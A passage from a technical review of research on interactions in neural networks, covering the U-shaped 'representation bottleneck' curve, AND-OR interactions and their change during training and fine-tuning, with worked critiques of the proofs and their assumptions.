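| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.287 | 0.316 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.82 | 0.122 | 0.149 |
| 4 | 210 | 0.64 | 0.044 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.55 | 0.034 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 210 | 0.45 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.27 | 0.041 | 0.149 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.057 | 0.316 |
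| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.091 | 1 |

The predicted curve falls to 3% of its starting value in the middle and then rises to only 9%, because the weight keeps shrinking as the context grows.

The two papers describe the mechanism differently. In 2021, Deng and colleagues attributed the weak learning at middle context sizes to gradients from many contexts pointing in different directions and mostly canceling when averaged. This matches the proof. The 2025 paper calls the number of contexts the "contextual variability" and attributes the weak learning to large gradient variance, but in the theorem the variance of the averaged gradient is smallest at middle sizes. The 2025 paper also concludes that learning strength falls as the number of contexts rises. The table has a small counterexample, since both fall from $m = 5$ to $m = 6$.

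The 2021 theorem gives the mean squared length of the components, but the 2025 paper defines $F^{(m)}$ as their mean length and states the same formula for it. The mean length equals the root of the mean squared length only if all the components are equally long. If half the pairs have components of length 2 and the other half have none, the mean length is 1 and the root is 1.41. The formula still gives the right proportions if the ratio between these two values is the same at every context size, but that is doubtful. Most dividends are close to zero and a few are large, and a component depends on a single dividend in the empty context but on an average of many in other contexts.

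### Testing the assumptions

ICLR 2022 selected the paper by Deng and colleagues for oral presentation, along with 54 others from 3,391 submissions. The proof is still only as reliable as its assumptions. Independence is the most important of these because the square root in the formula comes from it.

The 2021 proof includes no argument or test for its claim that gradients from different contexts are independent. The claim is implausible because a pair's joint effect includes the pair's own dividend in every context, and the joint effects in two overlapping contexts share further dividends. For example, if two patches add 3 to the output whenever both are visible, the gradient of that contribution appears in every $G_S$, and averaging does not remove it.

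Even weak dependence changes the prediction. If the gradients from any two contexts have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{\binom{n-2}{m}}\right),$$

which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, however many contexts there are. With 12 columns and $\rho = 0.1$, the relative learning strength is 0.18 at $m = 5$ instead of 0.034. It keeps falling to 0.08 at $m = 9$ and ends at 0.09, so the U has almost disappeared.

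The proof requires the gradients to have zero mean at each context size separately, and the 2025 paper states the assumption in this form. Taken literally, the assumption implies that interactions make no net contribution to the training step. The interaction components at each context size sum to a multiple of this mean, so they would sum to zero, and the entire step would equal $\Delta W_U$, the part for the independent effects and the fully masked input. The two-weight network described earlier violates the assumption, since its only joint effect has the gradient (4, 2) and supplies half of the step.

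To defend the assumption, Deng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet and computed the gradients of joint effects with respect to the weights of its first convolutional layer. They used 10 images, 10 pairs per image and 1,000 contexts, and projected the gradients onto the five directions in which they varied most. After 40 epochs, the projected gradients had means between −0.04 and 0.08 and standard deviations between 0.19 and 1.55. They concluded that the means were almost zero.

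But the means must be negligible compared with the spread of the averaged gradient, which is much smaller than the spread of single gradients. In a photograph divided into 14 × 14 = 196 patches, a pair of patches has about $10^{57}$ contexts with half of the other patches visible. If the gradients were independent across contexts, their average would have a spread about $10^{28}$ times smaller than a single gradient, and no feasible sample could show that the mean is small enough.

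The measurement also puts the assumptions of zero mean and independence in conflict. In one direction, with 95% of the patches visible, the mean was 0.080 and the standard deviation 0.975. If the 100,000 gradients (10 × 10 × 1,000) were independent, the standard error would be about 0.003, and the mean would be 26 standard errors from zero. The measured mean is compatible with a true mean of zero only if the gradients are strongly correlated, which would violate independence.

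One could test independence directly, with little extra work, by averaging the 1,000 gradients for a single pair and checking whether the spread shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32.

**Equal variance.** The same measurements show that gradients vary more in larger contexts. These are the standard deviations in the main direction:

| | 5% of patches visible | 50% visible | 95% visible |
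|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.100 | 0.174 | 0.228 |
| After 40 epochs | 0.404 | 0.868 | 1.547 |

Deng and colleagues consider these differences negligible because the factor from the number of contexts varies far more. This is reasonable for the middle of the curve when $n$ is 196. It doesn't apply to a comparison of 5% with 95%, where the numbers of contexts are almost the same and the standard deviation differs nearly fourfold after training.

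The reply also conflicts with how Deng and colleagues compare the theorem with the data. With 196 patches, the formula predicts that learning strength, relative to the empty context, is about $10^{-29}$ in the middle and less than $10^{-8}$ when only 10 other patches are visible. The measured interactions are still strong at that size, so the formula fails badly with the true number of players, $n$. Deng and colleagues replace $n$ with a smaller number $n'$, arguing that a network's internal representation is redundant and has fewer effective dimensions than the input. The resulting curves closely match the measured ones.

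This argument is less convincing because the binomial coefficient counts sets of visible patches, not internal dimensions, and redundancy in the network's representation does not reduce the number of these sets. In practice, $n'$ is a free parameter that sets the depth of the valley. The lowest predicted value is 0.03 for $n' = 12$, 0.11 for $n' = 8$ and 0.20 for $n' = 6$, where the curve no longer rises at the right. A small $n'$ also weakens the defence of equal variance, because the number of contexts then varies much less. With $n' = 8$, the predicted values are 0.11 at the lowest point and 0.14 at the right end, so a twofold difference in spread matters a great deal.

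Finally, the comparison is between $F^{(m)}$, which includes the weight $w^{(m)}$, and $J^{(m)}$, which doesn't. The weight has no effect on how fast a given step changes the interaction. If we remove it, the prediction becomes the last column of the 12-column table, a symmetric U that returns to 1. The predicted curve is therefore low at its right-hand end only because of the weight, and this low end helps it resemble curves in which small contexts dominate.

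Learning strength does not by itself determine interaction strength, because interaction strength results from many training steps, each of which also changes the interaction through all the other components. The formula also contains nothing about the data, so it cannot explain why tables and images have different curves unless $n'$ happens to differ between them in a way that accounts for it.

### A random function has the same kind of curve

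The proof does not require the vectors $G_S$ to be gradients, so any independent quantities with mean zero would cancel in the same way. The calculation below, which comes from neither paper, therefore checks what $J^{(m)}$ looks like when nothing has been learned.

Suppose every masked output $v(S)$ is a separate random number, drawn from the same normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$. A joint effect combines four different outputs, so it has variance $4\tau^2$. For a given pair, different contexts involve entirely different outputs, so the joint effects are independent. Averaging over all contexts of size $m$ gives

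$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl[I^{(m)}(i,j)\bigr] = \frac{4\tau^2}{\binom{n-2}{m}}.$$

The typical size of an interaction is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{m}}$. With 12 players, this is again the last column of the table, which falls from 1 to 0.063 and returns to 1. The interaction strength is U-shaped even without a network, data or training, with $J^{(0)}$ and $J^{(10)}$ at about 3.3 and $J^{(5)}$ at about 0.21.

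Of course, real networks don't give unrelated outputs when a single patch changes. A more realistic random function has similar outputs for similar masks. Suppose the correlation between two masked outputs is 0.98 if the masks differ in one patch, $0.98^2$ if they differ in two, and in general $0.98^d$ if they differ in $d$. The joint effects of one pair in two contexts then also have correlation $0.98^d$, where $d$ is the number of patches that are visible in one context and hidden in the other. The variance of $I^{(m)}$ is proportional to the average of $0.98^d$ over two random contexts of size $m$, and $d$ itself averages

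$$\frac{2m(n-2-m)}{n-2}.$$

With 196 patches, $d$ is 0 for the empty context, about 19 for contexts of 10 patches and 97 for contexts of 97. Relative to the empty context, the typical size of an interaction is then:

| Other patches visible | 0 | 10 | 20 | 49 | 97 | 145 | 174 | 184 | 194 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of interaction | 1 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1 |

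This is a smooth U with broad arms, and it uses the true number of patches instead of a fitted $n'$. The correlation of 0.98 is arbitrary, and a lower one makes the U deeper, but any function of this kind produces a U because two medium-sized contexts usually differ in many more patches than two nearly empty or nearly full ones.

This supports part of the 2025 paper's intuition. The paper's illustrations show half-visible birds whose visible parts vary widely, and such variety does cause cancellation. But the cancellation depends on how much the contexts differ, not on how many there are. It also affects the interactions of an untrained function just as it affects the gradients of a network in training.

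Deng and colleagues' method of estimating $J^{(m)}$ gives another reason to doubt that the number of contexts matters. They average over 100 random contexts whether the pair has $10^{16}$ of them, as with 10 visible patches, or $10^{57}$. If joint effects were independent across contexts, this averaging would shrink them about tenfold in both cases. The estimated curve would then be high at the empty context, low and flat at the sizes in between, and high again at the full context. The reported curves are still high at $0.05n$, so joint effects must be correlated across contexts or differ in magnitude.

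Sampling also limits how small an interaction the estimates can detect. If a pair's true interaction is zero but its joint effect varies from context to context, the average over 100 sampled contexts will usually not be zero, and its absolute value adds to $J^{(m)}$. Repeating the estimate doesn't reveal this upward bias, because it appears every time.

Weak average interactions can also come from strong joint effects that cancel, as in the earlier game with four players. The gradient measurements suggest something similar for middle contexts. The gradients of single joint effects were about twice as spread out with half the patches visible as with 5% visible, so training still seems to influence individual joint effects in half-visible images.

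Showing that networks fail to learn interactions in middle contexts would require measuring the average of $|\Delta v(i,j,S)|$, with the absolute value taken before averaging over contexts. If that average also dips in the middle, joint effects there are weak. If it stays level, the network has plenty of joint effects in middle contexts, but they depend on exactly which other players are present. The signed average still matters for decomposing the output, since the efficiency identity sums signed averages, but it can't distinguish a network with no joint effects from one whose joint effects cancel.

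The U appears at epoch 10, so the pattern doesn't depend on long training, but by then the network has seen every training image ten times. The best control would be to measure $J^{(m)}$ with the initial random weights, using the same images and masks. This would show how much of the curve comes from the architecture and from averaging. The difference between this curve and the trained network's would be evidence about learning.

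### Evidence that training changes the curve

Random functions can explain why a U appears, but not why two networks with the same architecture have different curves. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports such differences. It compares networks trained for classification from random initial weights with networks pretrained to reconstruct the missing parts of images in which many patches are hidden. Both kinds were measured for $J^{(m)}$ on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

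Without pretraining, a small vision transformer had its strongest interactions in contexts of fewer than $0.05n$ patches. Pretraining strengthened its interactions in contexts of about $0.05n$ to $0.5n$ patches. For a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the range was about $0.1n$ to $0.55n$. Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of pretraining works because it teaches networks to use interactions in middle contexts. It typically hides 60% or 70% of the patches, so the network has to predict each missing patch from a middle-sized context.

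A simpler possibility is that the pretrained network just works better on half-masked images. Measuring $J^{(m)}$ in the middle range means running the network on such images, which are common in its pretraining but rare in normal training. The same paper found that pretrained networks kept more of their accuracy when random patches were hidden. Its proposed method also fills hidden patches with the average colour, much like the usual baseline for $J^{(m)}$. The increase could therefore reflect better performance on the masks used in the measurement, rather than greater reliance on middle contexts when the network is given the whole image. Repeating the measurement with a different baseline would help separate the two explanations. Because $J^{(m)}$ is relative, some of the rise in the middle could also come from a fall at the ends.

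The same research group then designed an architecture, MogaNet, to address the bottleneck (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They measured interactions on ImageNet photographs divided into 14 × 14 patches. DeiT, a vision transformer, had strong interactions in very small and very large contexts but not in between. SLaK, a convolutional network, also had weak interactions in middle contexts, even though its filters cover areas as large as 51 × 51 positions. MogaNet had stronger interactions in that range than either network.

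MogaNet processes features through three parallel branches, whose filters cover small, medium and large areas, and a gating step then sets how much of each feature to keep. Li and colleagues describe the branches as capturing low-, middle- and high-order interactions. This description confuses distance with context size. A filter's width determines how far apart two patches can be and still affect each other within one layer, while $m$ counts visible patches anywhere in the image. Ten visible patches scattered across a photograph form a small context that covers a large area. SLaK's result fits this distinction, because its very wide filters did not produce strong interactions in middle contexts.

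The accuracy results don't show whether middle contexts are useful. In a small version of the network, replacing a single 7 × 7 filter with the three branches raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.5% to 78.0%, with almost no extra weights. The paper suggests that MogaNet's efficiency probably comes from its interactions in middle contexts. But the branches change many things about a network besides $J^{(m)}$, and Deng and colleagues found similar accuracies in networks they had trained to have very different curves.

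Graph neural networks, which process molecules and other systems of connected parts, also seem to favour some context sizes over others. The sizes they favour depend partly on whether the graph connects each part to all the others or only to its nearest neighbours. Both graphs have the same number of contexts, so this is further evidence that the curve reflects more than that number.

These results extend the finding to other architectures and research groups, but they are not fully independent replications. Both image studies use the definition of $J^{(m)}$ from the 2021 paper, and the pretraining study also follows its sampling procedure. If averaging over contexts produces part of the U shape, it does so in their measurements too.

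## How AND and OR interactions change during training

Another way to track interactions during training is to sort them by the number of interacting players instead of the size of the context around a pair. Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which also produced the work on the bottleneck, uses an extended form of Harsanyi dividends to do this. The group reports that training first reduces a network's interactions to those among a few players, then adds interactions among more players as the network begins to overfit.

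### AND effects and OR effects

Because dividends work like a logical AND, they describe redundancy clumsily. Suppose any one of three patches is enough to raise the score from 0 to 4. The dividends are 4 for each patch, −4 for each pair and 4 for the triple, so this simple rule produces seven terms whose absolute values sum to 28. Ten such patches would produce 1,023 terms.

An OR interaction instead adds its effect when at least one member of the group is present. To use both kinds, we split every masked output into two parts, $v(S) = v_{\text{and}}(S) + v_{\text{or}}(S)$, and compute

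$$I_{\text{and}}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v_{\text{and}}(T), \qquad I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v_{\text{or}}(N \setminus T).$$

The first formula is the dividend of $v_{\text{and}}$. The second swaps the roles of present and absent players. If we assign the whole output of the three-patch rule to $v_{\text{or}}$, the rule has a single OR effect of 4.

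The output $v(S)$ can be split into an AND part and an OR part in many ways. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets $v_{\text{and}}(S) = \tfrac12 v(S) + \gamma_S$ and $v_{\text{or}}(S) = \tfrac12 v(S) - \gamma_S$, with one free number $\gamma_S$ for each masked input. It chooses these numbers to minimise the total absolute effect, $\sum_S |I_{\text{and}}(S)| + |I_{\text{or}}(S)|$, which favours descriptions with few terms.

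This minimum is not always unique. Suppose two patches each add 1 to the output regardless of the other. Two independent effects of 1 describe this, with a total of 2. An AND effect of 1 and an OR effect of 1 for the pair also describe it with a total of 2, because only the OR effect counts when one patch is present and both effects count when both patches are. Ten such patches could therefore appear as ten independent effects or as ten pairwise interactions, since both descriptions have the same total. Any plot of AND-OR effects by group size has the same ambiguity.

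### Exact matching and sparsity

The effects define a surrogate model that reproduces the network's output on every masked input:

$$v(S) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} I_{\text{and}}(T) + \sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} I_{\text{or}}(T).$$

This identity, which Zhang's group calls universal matching, is inclusion-exclusion applied twice, and it holds for any function and any choice of $\gamma_S$. The interactions would match a table of 1,024 random numbers as well as they match a trained network's outputs. Zhang's group treats universal matching as part of the case that the interactions are the network's basic patterns of inference, but the empirical claim is sparsity, that a few large effects are enough to approximate all the masked outputs.

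Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, a paper at the ICLR conference, give conditions under which a network has few large dividends. Let $\bar u(m)$ be the average of $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$ over all sets of $m$ players. The theorem assumes three things:

- No group of more than $M$ players has a nonzero dividend, for some $M$ below $n$.
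- The average output $\bar u(m)$ never falls as $m$ grows.
- Masking doesn't reduce the average output too sharply: $\bar u(m') \ge (m'/m)^p\, \bar u(m)$ whenever $m' \le m$. With $p = 1$, half the players keep at least half of the average gain.

The proof works with totals. A group of $k$ players falls inside a random set of $m$ with probability $\binom{m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, so if $A^{(k)}$ is the sum of all dividends of groups of size $k$,

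$$\bar u(m) = \sum_{k} \frac{\binom{m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, A^{(k)}.$$

The conditions restrict the averages on the left, which keeps each sum $A^{(k)}$ to roughly a power of $n$, even though there are $2^n$ groups. The theorem then bounds the number of groups with large dividends using $\eta^{(k)}$, the ratio of $A^{(k)}$ to the sum of the dividends' absolute values. At most $|A^{(k)}|/(\tau\,|\eta^{(k)}|)$ groups of size $k$ can have dividends with absolute value $\tau$ or more.

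The theorem is weakest at that last step. If positive and negative dividends nearly cancel, $\eta^{(k)}$ is close to zero and the bound is too large to be useful. The three conditions don't prevent this. Calculating $\eta^{(k)}$ also requires all the dividends, and once those are known, the large ones can be counted directly without the bound.

Ren and colleagues compared the bound with real counts on 1,000 sentences from a question-answering dataset. They used ten words per sentence, which makes 1,024 groups, and counted dividends above 5% of the largest:

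| Language model | Sentences meeting the second condition | Large dividends per sentence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 184 |

Sentences that broke the second condition also had few large dividends, between 43 and 80 on average, so the condition isn't necessary for sparsity. The paper lists cases where sparsity fails, including outputs with random noise, outputs that depend on whether the number of present players is odd or even, and OR rules with many members. The OR extension handles the last case, but *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that the theorem doesn't cover AND and OR effects used together.

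In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (August 2026) address the combined case with only two conditions. The average output must rise with the number of players present, and its second difference must stay below a constant divided by $n$. As shown earlier, this second difference is the average of $I^{(m)}(i,j)$ over all pairs, so the new condition requires the average pair interaction to be small at every context size. The argument relies partly on simulation. They draw 10,000 random sequences of average outputs that meet the conditions and take the 95th percentile of a quantity that bounds the number of large effects. The bound still depends on cancellation, which they measure separately. The uncancelled share averages 0.38 for language models and 0.25 for image networks.

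The counts are more persuasive than the theorems. Across image networks, a point-cloud network and language models with up to 14 billion weights, Zhang and colleagues found between 10 and 79 large effects per input, out of about 2,000 in most cases. The 100 largest effects reproduced the masked outputs with an $R^2$ of 0.997. A comparison with simpler descriptions would help, since ten independent effects plus 45 pair interactions already make 55 terms. Ten players are also too few to tell whether the count grows like a power of $n$ or exponentially.

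The ProxySPEX results, from other researchers, also support sparsity, but of Fourier coefficients rather than dividends. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AND-OR interactions are only one possible representation of what a network computes.

### Two phases of training

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) first reported a pattern in how interactions change during training, in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*. Ren and colleagues then repeated the measurements in their NeurIPS paper and proposed a proof. The networks were LeNet, AlexNet and several VGGs for images, two small BERT models for film reviews, and DGCNN for three-dimensional shapes. The image datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and a set of bird photographs.

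For most images, the experiment divides the output of an early layer into an 8 × 8 grid and draws ten patches at random from the central 36. These ten patches are the players, and masking a patch sets its features to zero. The other 54 patches are never masked. An interaction counts as salient if its absolute effect is at least 3% of the average of $|v(N) - v(\emptyset)|$ over the inputs. For each group size, the experiment adds up the salient effects and divides the total by the mean total over all sizes.

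Before training, interactions among medium-sized groups of players dominate, and the plot of strength against group size looks like a spindle. In the first phase of training, interactions among medium and large groups weaken until mostly single players and very small groups remain. In the second phase, interactions among larger groups gradually return. The gap between training and test loss is small during the first phase and widens soon after the second begins.

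Part of this agreement comes from the method, because Zhang and colleagues defined the boundary between the phases as the epoch when the loss gap started to grow. It is still informative that the networks had almost no large groups at that epoch and acquired them later.

The first phase could also be an effect of the threshold used to count interactions. The threshold is a fraction of how much the output changes when all ten players are removed, and this change normally grows a great deal during training. Suppose it grows from 0.1 to 10. The threshold then rises from 0.003 to 0.3, and an initial interaction of 0.01 drops out of the count even if training never touches it. The plots show relative strength, so they can't distinguish between training that removes the initial interactions and training that leaves them unchanged while the threshold rises. Plotting the unnormalised effects would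 settle this.

The link between large groups and overfitting has better support. Zhang and colleagues mislabelled 0.17% of the training images. A network can only memorise such labels, and the networks used much larger groups for these images than for correctly labelled ones. In the 2026 experiments, Zhang, Ren and Lou trained two VGG-16 networks on separate halves of Tiny-ImageNet and checked which effects appeared in both with the same sign. Over 70% of single-player effects did, compared with about 33% of six-player effects.

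Chance alone would produce some of that decline. If each network marked five of the ten single players at random, about half the marks would coincide, but five random marks among the 210 groups of six would almost never coincide. Cheng and colleagues offer a fairer comparison between sizes $m$ and $n - m$, which have equal numbers of groups. The marked groups still overlapped more between networks at the smaller size.

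Test accuracy keeps rising for a while as the larger groups appear in the second phase, so overfitting doesn't start exactly when that phase does. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, describe three phases instead. In the second, the network learns larger interactions that generalise less well, but the test loss still falls. The widening gap between training and test loss dominates only in the third. According to *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025), only some training samples gain large, mutually cancelling interactions during overfitting. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) reports that the interactions added during overfitting have a spindle-shaped distribution, like the one before training.

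### Training as shrinking noise

The proof of the two phases considers AND effects only. It writes the output as a weighted sum of triggers,

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} w_T\, J_T(S),$$

where $J_T(S)$ is 1 if all of $T$ is present in $S$ and 0 otherwise, so each weight $w_T$ is a dividend. Ren and colleagues then treat training as a linear regression that fits these weights to the masked outputs of the finished network, whose dividends are $w^*$.

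To describe intermediate stages, they add noise to the triggers. If every masked output has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the dividend of a group of $k$ players combines $2^k$ of these outputs and has noise variance $2^k\sigma^2$. The proof assumes that the triggers have this same variance and that their noise is independent. Minimising the expected squared error gives

$$\hat w = \bigl(J^\top J + 2^n D\bigr)^{-1} J^\top J\, w^*,$$

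where $J$ is the table of triggers for all masked inputs and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $2^{|T|}\sigma^2$. This is ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks weights towards zero, with a penalty that doubles for each extra player in the group.

Two patches are enough to show what the formula does. Suppose that in the finished network each has an independent effect of 1 and the pair has a dividend of 1:

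| Noise variance $\sigma^2$ | Each independent effect | Pair's dividend | Ratio of pair to single |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the noise shrinks, the pair catches up. Ren and colleagues state the general result in terms of the row norms of the matrix that maps $w^*$ to $\hat w$, and check it numerically for 6 to 14 players. On this account, the network moves from random initial interactions to the solution for large $\sigma^2$ in the first phase, and $\sigma^2$ gradually falls in the second.

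The predicted distributions match the measured ones well across the networks tested. But the prediction starts from the finished network's interactions, and the researchers chose the $\sigma^2$ that fitted best at each epoch. Given the same end point and one adjustable number per epoch, many rules that penalise large groups more than small ones would trace a similar path.

The proof relies on assumptions that do not match real training. The regression fits all $2^n$ masked outputs, whereas ordinary training computes a loss only on the full input. The proof also assumes that the noise level falls during training, because its derivation includes no gradient, learning rate or dataset from which to calculate that level. The result is better read as a compact description of the second phase than as an explanation of why gradient descent produces it.

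### A spindle and a U from the same function

Before training, this distribution peaks at medium group sizes, while the U-shaped curves in the previous section are lowest at medium context sizes. A single random function produces both shapes, so the findings don't contradict each other.

Take ten players and let every masked output be an independent random number with the same variance. The dividend of a group of $k$ players then has a typical size proportional to $2^{k/2}$, by the calculation that the proof uses for noise. There are $\binom{10}{k}$ such groups, so their total absolute size is proportional to $\binom{10}{k}\,2^{k/2}$. For the same function, the typical size of $I^{(m)}(i,j)$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\binom{8}{m}}$. Relative to the highest value in each row:

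| Group size or context size | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total dividends, by group size | – | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Pair interaction, by context size | 1 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 1 | – | – |

The first row adds up absolute values over groups, so the sizes with the most groups have the largest totals. The second row averages signed values over contexts, and these values cancel most at the sizes with the most contexts.

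Zhang and colleagues also derived a spindle from random interactions, but assumed the same variance for every group size. The total for groups of size $k$ is then proportional to $\binom{10}{k}$ and peaks at 5 instead of 6. The later paper's lemma about noise implies that variance grows with group size, as assumed here.

In a smoother random function, interactions are concentrated in small groups. As before, let the correlation between two masked outputs be $r^d$ if the masks differ in $d$ players. The variance of a dividend is then proportional to $(2-2r)^k$ for a group of $k$ players. With $r = 0.5$, it is the same for every group size, as the earlier spindle assumed. With $r = 0.98$, the totals for group sizes 1 to 4 are 1, 0.90, 0.48 and 0.17 relative to the largest, and they keep falling for larger groups. So an untrained function can look like a network at the end of the first phase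 if masking one player changes its output only a little. The two phases may therefore mean that the output first becomes smoother as a function of the mask and later becomes rougher again.

Deng and colleagues found that the curve of $I^{(m)}(i,j)$ is U-shaped from early in training. This is hard to explain if only independent effects and pair dividends remain after the first phase, because a pair's own dividend counts equally at every context size, so the curve would be flat.

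The difference may arise because the two experiments mask different patches. Deng and colleagues masked every patch outside the pair and its context. In the AND-OR experiments, 54 of the 64 patches are always visible, so a pair's own dividend corresponds, in the game on the whole image, to the pair's joint effect in a context of 54 other patches, which would belong to the right arm of the U. The threshold also matters, because it discards many small dividends that still contribute to $I^{(m)}$. The dividends and $I^{(m)}$ can be computed from the same 1,024 masked outputs, so computing both for one set of ten patches at each epoch would be an easy way to test these explanations.

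### From layer to layer

Interactions can also change from one layer of a trained network to the next. Cheng and colleagues froze the network's weights, trained a linear classifier on each layer's features, and used the classifier's log-odds as the value function. They compared each layer's salient interactions with those of the final output, in image networks and in BERT models that classify film reviews.

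In most of the networks, early and middle layers contained most of the final interactions, along with many that the output doesn't use. Later layers mainly removed the unused ones. In ResNet-20, the later layers removed large groups of interactions and added almost none. However, a linear classifier can miss interactions that a layer encodes nonlinearly, so an interaction that seems to disappear may still be present.

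Cheng and colleagues also added slight random noise to the inputs and found that the effects of large groups varied more, relative to their average size, than those of small groups. They take this as evidence that small groups are more stable. Some of the difference follows from how the effects are defined, because a larger group's effect combines more masked outputs and therefore more of their noise.

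### Fine-tuning language models

In May 2026 the group extended the account to supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model further on examples of good answers. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion weights on datasets of emotions, legal reasoning and general instructions. They sorted the interactions into those each model kept throughout, those it lost and those it gained.

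Most of the lost interactions disappeared within roughly the first 1,000 steps. They mainly involved many words, their positive and negative effects nearly cancelled, and almost none appeared in a second model with a different architecture. The preserved interactions involved few words, and in most cases the second model shared more than half of their total effect. Later fine-tuning added many large, cancelling interactions while the gap between training and test loss widened. The paper concludes that fine-tuning mostly removes noise, that this useful stage is short, and that developers could use interactions to decide when to stop.

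The sorting rule itself makes this result more likely. An interaction counts as preserved only if it stays above the threshold at every checkpoint. A weak one that dips below the threshold once and then returns counts as newly gained. Strong interactions therefore tend to be classed as preserved, and weak, fluctuating ones as lost or gained, even if fine-tuning only perturbs them slightly at random. Repeating the analysis on a model whose weights receive small random changes would show how much of the contrast comes from the sorting rule.

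Different language models seem to share some of their interactions. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, compared pairs of models predicting the same word from the same prompt, using financial texts and Wikipedia articles. Shared interactions involved fewer words than unshared ones, cancelled each other out less and accounted for most of the prediction score. More advanced models had more interactions in common.

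Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems that the models really use these interactions. Two models that give similar scores to the same masked prompts will have similar interactions whatever happens inside them, because the interactions are computed only from the scores. Zhang's group also made the measurements of both phases, using closely related procedures. Other researchers could test the pattern without relying on the AND-OR split by repeating the measurements with plain dividends, a fixed absolute threshold and an untrained network as a control.

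## Training losses that favour or suppress chosen context sizes

The networks described so far were trained without controlling the context size of their interactions. To test whether context size affects accuracy or robustness, researchers have to change it and measure the effect. Deng and colleagues did this in both of their papers by adding terms to the training loss. These terms changed the interaction curves, but they also trained the networks to give particular outputs on masked inputs, which could itself affect robustness.

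### Comparing two masked inputs

Both added losses use the same quantity. Let $S_2$ be a random set containing a fraction $r_2$ of the players, and let $S_1$ be a random subset of it containing a fraction $r_1$ of all players. Then

$$\Delta u(r_1, r_2) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[v(S_2) - \frac{r_2}{r_1}\,v(S_1)\Bigr] = \bar v_{r_2 n} - \frac{r_2}{r_1}\,\bar v_{r_1 n},$$

where $\bar v_k$ is again the average output with $k$ players present. If the fully masked output is zero and each player always adds the same amount, the output grows in proportion to the number of players and $\Delta u$ is zero.

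To express $\Delta u$ in terms of interactions, we apply the efficiency identity to a random set of $k$ players as if it were the whole input. Averaging over these sets gives

$$\bar v_k = v(\emptyset) + \frac{k}{n}\sum_i \mu_i + \sum_{m=0}^{k-2} \frac{k-1-m}{n(n-1)} \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} I^{(m)}(i,j).$$

The independent effects cancel in the subtraction. What remains is $(1 - r_2/r_1)\,v(\emptyset)$ plus the interactions, with the weights

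$$\tilde w^{(m)} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \times \begin{cases} (r_2/r_1 - 1)(m+1) & \text{if } m \le r_1 n - 2,\\ r_2 n - m - 1 & \text{if } r_1 n - 2 < m \le r_2 n - 2,\\ 0 & \text{if } m > r_2 n - 2. \end{cases}$$

In the three-patch example, the average output is 7/3 with two patches and 11 with all three, so $\Delta u$ = 11 − 1.5 × 7/3 = 7.5. Empty contexts contribute 0.5 of this, and contexts of one patch contribute 7.

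The weights form a triangle when plotted against context size. With 100 players, $r_1 = 0.3$ and $r_2 = 0.7$, they rise linearly from the empty context to a peak 30 times as high at $m = 29$, then fall linearly to zero at $m = 69$. Contexts of fewer than 30 players receive 44% of the total weight.

Deng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the subtraction leaves only the interactions that appear as the context grows from $r_1 n$ to $r_2 n$. Their formula contradicts this. For $r_1 = 0.7$ and $r_2 = 1$, the pair they use to suppress large contexts, 71% of the weight falls on contexts of fewer than 70 players. The 2021 paper instead states that $\Delta u$ covers all contexts from the empty one up to size $r_2 n$, and reports as an experimental finding that the losses mainly affect the intended range.

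The formula divides by zero when $r_1 = 0$, so an appendix to the 2021 paper defines $\Delta u(0, r_2)$ as $\bar v_{r_2 n} - v(\emptyset)$. Under this definition, the independent effects no longer cancel. With two of the three patches present, $\Delta u(0, r_2)$ is 7/3, of which 4/3 comes from independent effects and 1 from interactions. A loss that suppresses $\Delta u(0, r_2)$ therefore also suppresses the players' independent effects.

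### The encouraging and suppressing losses

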